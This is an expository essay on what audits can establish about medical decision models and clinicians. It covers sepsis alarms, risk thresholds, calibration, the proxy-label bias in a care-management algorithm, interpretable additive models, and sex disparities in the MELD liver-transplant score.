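# Auditing medical decision models and clinicians: what an audit can and cannot establish

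## What is being audited: objective, model and clinician

A medical decision model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns a risk estimate or a recommendation. Some models are short equations that a doctor could work out on paper. Others are learned models, in which a computer fits the rule to the records of past patients instead of a person writing it out. Clinicians do the same work by judgement. A *clinical decision function* is any equation, learned model or clinician that turns facts about a patient into a risk estimate or a recommendation.

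An *audit* is a planned examination against a stated standard. Learned models are difficult to audit because people write down the aim, but training produces the rule the model follows. An auditor can read the aim but has to find out what the rule does, since it exists only as a large set of numbers. Researchers disagree on whether anyone can examine and correct such a rule as easily as a written aim, and on whether a human clinician is any easier to examine.

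### The parts of a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors want to treat it early, often before the diagnosis is certain. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic health records, also sells a sepsis alarm. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

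Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The model's *inputs* are facts already in the record: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines, procedures and earlier use of care. The *label* is the recorded quantity the model is meant to predict. Here it is sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that a computer can apply to the record afterwards. Roughly, the patient's organs must have begun to fail around the time of a suspected infection, where "suspected" means that someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics.

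The *loss* is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and training searches for a rule that keeps it small. For a yes-or-no label, the usual choice is the logarithmic loss. If a patient turns out to have sepsis, a prediction of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes add much more to the total. In its plain form, this loss treats a missed case and a false alarm alike, so any judgment that one is worse has to be added later.

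Training produces the *learned model*, in this case a set of gradient-boosted trees. These are many small flow charts whose outputs are added together, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Epic set the design and the list of inputs, and the hospital group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. That training determined the branches, which nobody wrote by hand. Every 15 minutes the model gives each adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100. A score that reaches the *decision threshold* triggers the *action*, which is an alert to a nurse or doctor, who may examine the patient, draw blood cultures or start antibiotics. At Mass General Brigham the model ran silently so that the researchers could test it before anyone relied on it.

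### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that a patient's risk of sepsis is p. Working up a patient who does not have sepsis has a cost, C_FP (for false positive), and leaving a septic patient alone has a cost, C_FN (for false negative). Each is the extra harm compared with the right decision for that patient. Acting wastes effort only if the patient has no sepsis, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Waiting does harm only if the patient has sepsis, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The two are equal at

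p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and above that risk it is better to act. If people judge a missed case to be nine times as bad as an unneeded work-up, then p* = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10.

An auditor will mostly use the formula in reverse, to infer from a chosen risk threshold how someone weighs a missed case against an unnecessary intervention. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a methods paper, gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* points out that the 7.5% risk some have proposed as a starting point for statins implies a ratio of about twelve to one, so a committee that adopts this threshold has taken a position on the ratio even if it never discussed it.

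This applies only if p is a real risk. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the Epic model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital that accepted the nine-to-one ratio would first have to find out which score corresponds to a 10% risk, because setting the alarm at a score of 10 would be a mistake.

### Discrimination and calibration

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. For example, a model might estimate the risk of sepsis at 40% and 15% for two patients who develop it, and at 20%, 10% and 5% for three who do not. In five of the six possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, the septic patient has the higher estimate. The usual measure of discrimination, called the AUC, AUROC or C statistic, is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which here is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would average 0.5.

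Halving all five predictions keeps their order the same, so the AUC is still 0.83. But with an alarm threshold of 10%, the septic patient whose predicted risk fell from 15% to 7.5% no longer sets off the alarm. Halving the predictions has worsened their *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which the AUC does not measure. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the hospital average of 3% is well calibrated overall but cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

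Real models can also rank patients well but misstate their risks. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a simple score for primary care that ranked patients from a Dutch teaching hospital fairly well, with a C statistic of 0.80. Yet 1.4 times as many of them had sepsis as the score predicted. If the score underestimated every patient's risk by that factor, someone with a stated risk of 8% would really have a risk of about 11%. Under a nine-to-one judgement, which sets the threshold for a work-up at 10%, that patient would wrongly go without one.

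### Objective, behaviour and results

An auditor can examine what a model's makers aimed for, what the model does, or what happens to patients. Each requires different evidence, and people disagree about which matters most.

The *stated objective* consists of the label, the loss and the relative weight given to each kind of error. The first version of the Epic alarm had a poor label. Karandeep Singh, who helped test it, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. Billing habits differ between hospitals, and a model that learns to predict when doctors notice sepsis is of little help with the cases they miss. Epic has since adopted the consensus definition, as Becker's reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.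 The new label is better but still depends on what clinicians did, and Wong and colleagues concede that it leaves out septic patients who never received cultures and antibiotics.

Often nobody explicitly decides that a missed case is, say, nine times as bad as a false alarm. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital set the first version to alert at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic had suggested. Dutta and colleagues reported results at a score of 9, which gave the best balance between sensitivity (the share of septic patients who trigger an alert) and specificity (the share of other patients who don't). If the best balance means the highest sum of the two, a patient right at the cut-off has only the average risk, 2.9%, and alerting for that patient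 implies that a missed case is about 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

Even an explicit ratio reflects a particular party's values. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a short 14-year-old boy for whom growth hormone might add two centimetres. The boy may think the injections are worth it, while his doctor weighs rare side effects against a small gain, and the insurer may disagree with them both.

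How much hangs on this is easy to work out from the Boston figures. Of every 1,000 encounters about 29 involved sepsis. At a score of 9 the alarm caught 24 of those and also flagged 187 patients without sepsis. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives a measure that puts the two on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

where n is the number of patients and p_t the threshold risk. In effect it divides the false alarms by the cost ratio and subtracts them from the catches. At nineteen to one, 14 of the 24 catches remain. At nine to one, 3 remain. At four to one the answer is −23, and the hospital would be better off with no alarm. (All this credits the alarm with cases that the staff would have spotted anyway, so it is generous.) The model's outputs are identical in all three sums.

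*Behaviour* is what the model outputs for each possible patient. An auditor can only sample it, and has to choose a *reference standard* to score it against, meaning the diagnosis, outcome or expert verdict that counts as correct. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts hospital stays or single predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that one alarm had an AUC of 0.86 by hospital stay and 0.62 by single prediction. Timing matters too. Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.62 for the first Epic version when they counted every score before the patient met the definition of sepsis, but 0.47, no better than chance, when they dropped the scores that came after clinicians had begun tests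 or treatment. A figure for behaviour therefore means little unless the auditor states which patients, moments and reference standard were used.

*Results* are what happens to patients once the alarm is in use, and the evidence on them is thin. Wong and colleagues say their study of four health systems was not designed to measure deaths. For another alarm, TREWS, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of 6,877 septic patients in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, and those who responded quickly, or their patients, may have differed in other ways. An alarm that ranks patients well can still save no one if its alerts come too late or staff have stopped reading them.

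### The clinician's counterpart

A clinician also uses inputs, some of which are never recorded, such as how a patient looks. Instead of a label and a loss, the clinician has training and, later, whatever they learn about how past patients fared. Some thresholds come from guidelines, and these are not always carefully chosen. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* notes that two standard scoring systems for intensive care both set a cut-off for creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at 3.5 mg/dL, and argues that such memorable numbers may not fall at the point of lowest risk.

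A clinician has no written objective. A doctor who orders blood cultures for one feverish patient and sends another home has applied some threshold, which implies a ratio between the harm of a missed infection and the harm of an unnecessary test, but has recorded neither. Yu and colleagues observe that medical value judgements often emerge only indirectly. An auditor can try to infer the ratio from a long run of decisions, but has no document to check it against.

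Behaviour is easier to compare, because clinicians leave timestamped orders and notes. Wong and colleagues took the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. An earlier study, *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, scored triage nurses and an alarm on the same emergency patients. The nurses identified 54.3% of the septic patients and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the rest, while the alarm identified 76.4% and wrongly flagged 4.7%. Because sepsis was rare there, the alarm raised roughly twenty more false alarms than the nurses for each extra case it found. Whether it did better than the nurses depends, again, on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm.

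### Finding a fault and ruling one out

To *certify* a model is to show that it has no serious fault within a stated range of patients. Testing it and finding no serious fault is a weaker result. If an auditor checks 300 patients and finds no serious errors, the test excludes only error rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. With a true error rate of 1%, the auditor would still find no errors about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power 300 is 0.05). In a hospital group with 200,000 encounters in half a year, a 1% rate would mean 2,000 serious errors.

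That calculation assumes that the next patients resemble the 300. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its error rate was 2.5% overall but 50% among patients with abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease. The auditors found this group by looking at the errors one by one and noticing what several had in common. A group stays hidden if nobody thinks of it or if it is missing from the test set. No list covers all the groups, and just twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient make more than a million combinations.

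Finding a fault can also be difficult. One X-ray is enough to show that a program has missed an obvious fracture, but a fault in predicted risks shows up only as a pattern across many patients. If a patient with a predicted sepsis risk of 8% develops sepsis, that doesn't make the prediction wrong, since eight in a hundred such patients should. Anyone who checks enough subgroups will also find some where the model performs badly by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a subgroup finding as a lead to confirm in a larger sample.

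The stated objective is easier to audit than the model or the clinician because it is short. An auditor can read the entire label definition and cost ratio. The auditor may still misjudge them, but does not have to extrapolate from tested patients to untested ones.

### The steps of a medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues adapted their procedure from one that Raji and colleagues wrote for artificial intelligence in general. The adapted procedure has five stages and a follow-up, and either the developer or the hospital can run it.

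During *scoping*, the auditors define the intended use and impact. The hip program was meant to detect fractures of the upper thigh bone so that patients could go straight to an orthopaedic team, and its intended impact included faster surgery. The auditors also name any outcome so bad that it should never occur.

In *mapping*, auditors trace the path of the data and of the patient, and list what could go wrong at each point. They use failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. Each risk gets a score for severity, for likelihood and, where it makes sense, for how easily staff would catch the failure in time. The hip audit used scales from 1 to 4 and left out the detection score because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures. The combined score only ranks the risks. Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of safety, and do not claim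 that the exercise anticipates every risk.

*Artifact collection* means gathering test data, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself. Auditors rarely get full access to code and parameters, but Liu and colleagues think that submitting new cases and seeing the outputs gives most of the same benefit. They give low priority to the complete training data, since a model can make almost no errors on it and still do badly on new patients.

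*Testing* is the core of the audit. The auditors read through the model's errors for common features and surprises, then measure performance in subgroups, including the standard ones (age, sex, ethnicity, hospital) and those identified in the mapping. Where they can, they also deliberately alter inputs to see what misleads the model. Nearly all of this concerns the model's behaviour. Auditors consider the objective mostly during scoping, and they examine results only if someone goes on to measure the intended impact.

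In the last stage, *reflection*, the auditors decide what to do. A developer may retrain the model, change the threshold or narrow the intended use. A hospital usually cannot change the model, but it can add human checks, stop using the model for certain patients or switch it off. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance below which the model is withdrawn immediately. The auditors then write up their findings and set a date for the next audit. Liu and colleagues leave open who should do all this, since the work takes clinical and computing skills that medical schools do not teach together.

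## The view that models are easier to audit than clinicians

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan helped to show that some employers and a medical algorithm treated Black people worse than White people. In his newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he argues that the algorithm's bias was far easier to detect and correct than the employers'.

Mullainathan first studied employers, with Marianne Bertrand. They answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which were randomly given a distinctively Black name. Applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more calls for interview. The two spent months collecting advertisements, faxing résumés and waiting for employers to leave voicemail, but their result was only an average, which did not show that any one firm was at fault. They also could do little about the bias they found, because training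 people out of implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

Auditing the algorithm was desk work, which Mullainathan likens to asking "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times and comparing the answers by race. People explain their decisions after the fact, and their explanations shift. A risk score is the same every time for the same patient, so an auditor can change a single fact and see whether the score changes. In a talk published by Chicago Booth, his business school at the time, Mullainathan imagines a regulator running a million résumés through a hiring program and then changing the names from male to female. No human-resources manager would review that many résumés for a test.

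Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues make the legal version of the argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). ("Discrimination" here has its everyday meaning, not that of the ranking measure.) They argue that human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often cannot tell whether anyone has discriminated, whereas an algorithm has to be specific, so a court can examine it and see the trade-offs its makers accepted.

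Kleinberg and colleagues expect these benefits only "with the appropriate requirements in place", and Mullainathan writes that the proper regulation did not exist in 2019. He wants firms to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, much as financial firms keep records, and he wants a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine them. The auditors would need the training data as well as the program. A hiring program that considers only an applicant's college can ignore names and still shut out disadvantaged groups, and an auditor with the data could show that a fairer program was available. In the talk, he names regulatory capture as his biggest fear, because the makers have money at stake while the harm is spread thinly over the public.

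### Equal scores, unequal illness

The medical study is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, with Mullainathan as senior author. Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to about 200 million people a year.

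At the academic hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. A score above the 55th sent the patient's file to their primary-care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. The study used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending over the coming year. This was a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing people care about, in this case the need for care.

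To test the score, the researchers needed a measure of illness other than spending. They linked the scores to the hospital's electronic records and counted each patient's active chronic conditions. If the score tracks need equally well in both groups, then at any score R the average illness H should be the same:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and cholesterol also showed that Black patients were sicker. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-run blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the researchers estimated implies a 30% difference in mortality.

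The equation nearly holds when spending replaces illness. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. The algorithm was predicting spending, as its makers intended. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers consider other possible causes, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

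Even a perfectly accurate forecast of spending can produce the gap. Suppose that each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in a White patient and $1,500 in a Black patient. The forecast would then be $6,000 for both a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four.

The researchers showed the size of the gap by simulating its removal. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure overstates what a corrected algorithm would achieve, though people often quote it as an estimate of that. The researchers made the swaps knowing how many conditions each patient turned out to have, and a predictor does not have that information.

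### Other labels, and a trial correction

A second experiment shows more clearly what retraining can do. The researchers built three new models in the same way, again without race as an input, and changed only the label. One predicted total costs, one avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then looked at the 3% of held-out patients each model scored highest.

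| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at its own task and does reasonably well at the others. The models differ little on the usual measures of accuracy, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

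The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and confirmed the disparity. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

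This is the best evidence for Mullainathan's claim about repair. The fix required no new statistical method and no change in anyone's attitudes. According to the talk, companies, non-profits and academics had built five or six such algorithms, all with the same fault. He predicted that a corrected version would reach 50 million people by the end of that year. The 84% figure, however, comes from a trial on the manufacturer's data. The published study describes a wider rollout as a goal, and it did not test whether patients fared better.

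### What the audit needed

The test that Mullainathan finds attractive, asking the same question with one fact changed, would have found nothing here because race was not an input. If an auditor had relabelled a Black patient as White and left the claims unchanged, the score would have been the same. The résumé experiment works because an employer reads the name. The researchers found this fault by comparing scores with how ill the patients were, which requires a second set of data about the same patients.

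The algorithm ran on insurance claims, whereas the laboratory results and vital signs came from the hospital's own records. Obermeyer and colleagues call their access rare, since they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective as well as the patients' later outcomes, and most outside researchers get none of these for a commercial product. But missing data cannot fully explain why the fault lasted, because the manufacturer was able to repeat the analysis on its own patients as soon as someone suggested it.

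The comparison with the résumé study is also less even than it looks, because Bertrand and Mullainathan had to test employers covertly from outside, while the medical team had the files. With the same files, the team could also audit the doctors, at least statistically. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore closed perhaps a tenth of the gap between random selection and selection by predicted health, if they closed any of it, since the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant. Some of the ease that Mullainathan credits to software came from having good records. But the files gave the team no way to present the same patient to the same doctor again with one detail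 changed.

The algorithm openly used spending as its label, and the Society of Actuaries had compared it with nine other widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Yet the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors and the patients all missed the problem, as Obermeyer told a panel in 2021 (Healthcare Innovation, *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms and What Can Be Done About It?*). Reading an objective is easy, but noticing that cost and need diverge for one group of patients takes someone who knows both the data and the clinic. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) call bias from proxy labels "harder to detect" than other kinds, which fits poorly with the column's account of a technical and rote exercise.

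The case was also favourable for repair, because once the researchers had identified the label as the fault, they knew what to replace. The makers of the hip-fracture program that Liu and colleagues audited had asked for the right thing, but it still failed on abnormal bones. So the pattern Mullainathan describes in the talk, that whenever he has seen an algorithm do something really bad, the mistake lay in what people had asked it to do, cannot be true in general.

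### Who decides what need is

A harder objection is that someone has to choose a better label, and reasonable people will choose differently. Obermeyer and colleagues call the label perhaps the most important decision in building a predictor, and concede that any of their three labels could pass as a measure of who would benefit. Even "need" is a substitute for what the hospital wants to know, which is who will gain most from a care manager. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients, but someone with two badly managed conditions might gain more than someone with eight that no nurse can do much about.

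A label that seems closer to benefit can create problems of its own. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, discuss models used to decide who should have a scan for lung cancer. Some predict the chance of getting the disease, while another predicts how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, for reasons that researchers trace to income and geography among other things, so a model that predicts years gained may score them lower.

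Recorded diagnoses have the same problem as cost when used to measure illness. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that they depend on the clinician's judgement and on local resources. A patient who rarely sees a doctor receives few diagnoses. If that is more common among Black patients, the count of chronic conditions understates their illness, and the true gap in the Obermeyer study was wider than the one reported. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the more general point that doctors want to know what a patient would turn out to have if everyone got timely and accurate tests. No database contains that information, so publishing a model's label does not solve the problem.

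Mullainathan's side has a good reply to part of the objection. Doctors who choose patients for a programme also work from some idea of need, but nobody can tabulate what would happen if they adopted another. With a model, a committee can see before enrolling anyone that predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs reduces the spending captured by the top group by about a quarter and nearly doubles the group's Black share. This is the transparency about trade-offs that Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind. Obermeyer adds that once people have said what the score should convey, they can hold it to that standard without inspecting how the program works.

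Some labels are also wrong for a given job. *From Data to Wisdom (2026)* notes that predicted spending can properly inform an insurer's prices and reserves, but may be the wrong basis for choosing who gets extra care. Changing the label can also reveal something clinicians had overlooked. Slides published by the National Academies describe patients who report more knee pain than others with the same X-ray grade, a difference people often attribute to causes outside the knee. An algorithm trained with patients' own pain scores as labels, instead of clinicians' grades, accounted for much of the difference using only the X-rays.

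None of this settles whether a hospital's model should predict avoidable costs, which makes the top group 21.0% Black, or chronic conditions, which makes it 26.7% Black. People still have to argue about that choice, though the reply shows that they can do so openly and with numbers.

### Proxy labels in recent work

Later writers mostly ask why ordinary checks missed the problem with the cost label, rather than treating it as one company's mistake. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* stresses that the algorithm looked well calibrated across racial groups when it was evaluated against cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would also have cleared it, since cost is reliable, well measured and a fair guide to how much care people use.

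Better documentation might not have helped much either. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) argue that outside audits take a lot of labour and can miss root causes, and they want clinical systems to log where their data came from and how they reached each decision. They also describe HTI-1, a 2023 US federal rule that requires makers of certified health software to disclose inputs, intended scope and performance, including performance by demographic group. Such records are useful, but a log of the care-management algorithm would have recorded that the label was cost, which people already knew, and a performance table scored against cost would have looked fine. The team's own trial used 1,000 simulated patients with a gender bias they had built in, so they had a true answer to compare with, which nobody has in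 a hospital.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms (2026)* proposes testing whether a finished model predicts its intended target significantly better than something it should not be tracking, such as a sensitive attribute. A failure suggests that the developers framed the problem badly, even if the model's fairness statistics look good. The test needs a recorded version of the target, so an auditor who used spending as the target would learn little about medical need.

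*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* revisits the cost example using AEquity, a method that compares how well a model can learn each candidate label for each group. The paper reports that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. Needing so few records would make it practical to run the check before anyone builds the full model. However, the method can only choose among labels that someone has already recorded.

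*RISED (2026)*, a framework for testing medical decision tools before use, sets the strictest rules for measuring need. It requires a rank correlation of at least 0.70 between scores and need, and no subgroup may score more than 10 percentage points above or below its average need. The measure of need must make sense to a clinician, come from outside the model's own data, and not depend on the training label. If the verdict changes with the measure, the hospital should find an independent measure, but the framework does not treat the change as grounds for stopping deployment.

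Under the rule about the training label, chronic conditions were a fair measure for the original model in the Obermeyer study, which was trained on cost. The corrected model was trained on an index based partly on health, and its 84% improvement was measured in chronic conditions. If the index drew on those same conditions, the corrected model was tested on something close to its training label, and a separate measure such as blood pressure or later hospital admissions would have been a more demanding test.

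The label is harder to identify in a general-purpose language model. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables (2026)* tests whether such a model's urgency ratings depend on facts that should not directly affect them. The researchers took 32 such facts from the literature and ChatGPT's suggestions, then reviewed each by hand. The list includes insurance status, time of arrival and whether the patient came by ambulance. This is the kind of question Mullainathan asks, but somebody has to decide which facts should be irrelevant, and a triage nurse might reasonably consider arrival by ambulance relevant. If the ratings depend on insurance, the fix is less obvious than it was for the care-management score, because a general language model learns mainly from predicting text and there may be no triage label to replace with a better one.

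## The view that only readable models can be audited

The makers of the care-management score could repair it because the fault was in the label, which they had written down themselves. When the fault is in the learned rule instead, an auditor has no comparably short description to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes a way to avoid this problem in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use a model whose whole rule they can read.

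Rudin objects to the common practice of keeping an opaque model and adding an explanation afterwards. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, so an auditor has two models to check. The simpler model cannot match the original everywhere, because then nobody would need the original. If the two agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor reading it cannot tell which patients those are.

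A model that closely imitates another's predictions can still mislead people about how the other works. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, could have produced the pattern even if COMPAS didn't use race. She would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions. For image models, the usual explanation is a heat map of the regions that mattered most. Rudin shows a picture of a dog whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

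She also has practical objections to opaque models. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. She adds that a doctor with information missing from the model can adjust a readable score more sensibly than an opaque one.

The care-management study counts against the claim that only readable models can be audited, since Obermeyer's team found a serious fault without needing the model's rule. Rudin makes a weaker claim about bias, writing that it can be much easier to detect and debate in a readable model.

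### How an additive model works

One kind of readable model is the *additive model*, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the patient's risk, the x's are the inputs, and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. The left-hand side is the *log odds*, a scale on which the inputs' effects can be added without the risk passing 100%. In logistic regression, the older and simpler method, each f is a straight line. An additive model fits the shape of each f to the data, and anyone can plot the result.

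In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. They wanted to predict the risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A patient with a 10% risk has log odds of about −2.2. In the fitted model, being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the log odds, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient is unusual, the total is −0.85, a risk of 30%. A doctor who doubts that figure can see how much each curve contributed to it.

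The model also lets some pairs of inputs affect its prediction jointly, and a reader can view each pair's effect as a coloured grid. Cancer, for instance, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs along with its 46 single inputs, for a total of 56 terms.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The same records had caused trouble in the mid-1990s, when a large American project used them to test several kinds of model on pneumonia patients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

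Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the project was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, and without hospital care the asthmatic patients were at much higher risk. A hospital that followed the model could have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

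The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also get prompt treatment and so look safer than they were. The team therefore chose to use logistic regression on real patients, although it was less accurate.

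The 2015 additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, and this time it appeared as a graph that dipped below zero. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain dipped in the same way. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause for these two patterns, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana adds heart disease to the list in his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022).

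An expert can edit such a model by hand, deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. Redrawing is harder if nearly all the asthmatic patients had intensive care, because the expert cannot tell from the data how high the new line should go and has to get that number from elsewhere.

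A reader also cannot tell from the graph alone whether it needs editing. Caruana's slides describe the original model as correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Other features stayed unexplained, such as slight jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might account for the first jump, and that the second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently or might be an accident of the fitting. The graphs therefore gave them a good list of things to investigate, which is more than the neural networks had given the earlier team.

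Caruana and colleagues also built a larger additive model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, and they accept that experts cannot examine so many terms carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or looking at the few that matter most for one patient. This is useful, but a term that endangers a small group could rank low on most such lists. Rudin notes that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, and by that standard nobody can read this model as a whole.

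### MELD, a formula that disadvantaged women

A short written formula is the easiest kind of model to read. Many countries rank patients waiting for a liver by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which estimates how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant. The original version uses three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver clears, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a marker of kidney function. Any value below 1 counts as 1. A higher MELD score moves the patient up the transplant waiting list. A later version, MELD-Na, adds sodium.

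Women did worse than men under MELD, even though every coefficient has the sign a doctor would expect and sex is not an input. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women had 30% higher odds of death than men and a 10% higher risk of being removed from the transplant list because they had become too sick. Women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below under MELD.

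*GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* identifies creatinine as the main cause of these disparities. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman's reading can look healthy when her kidneys are not. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* gives German figures for transplant recipients who were not on dialysis. The women had lower creatinine than the men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL), but their kidneys filtered less blood (52 against 69 mL a minute).

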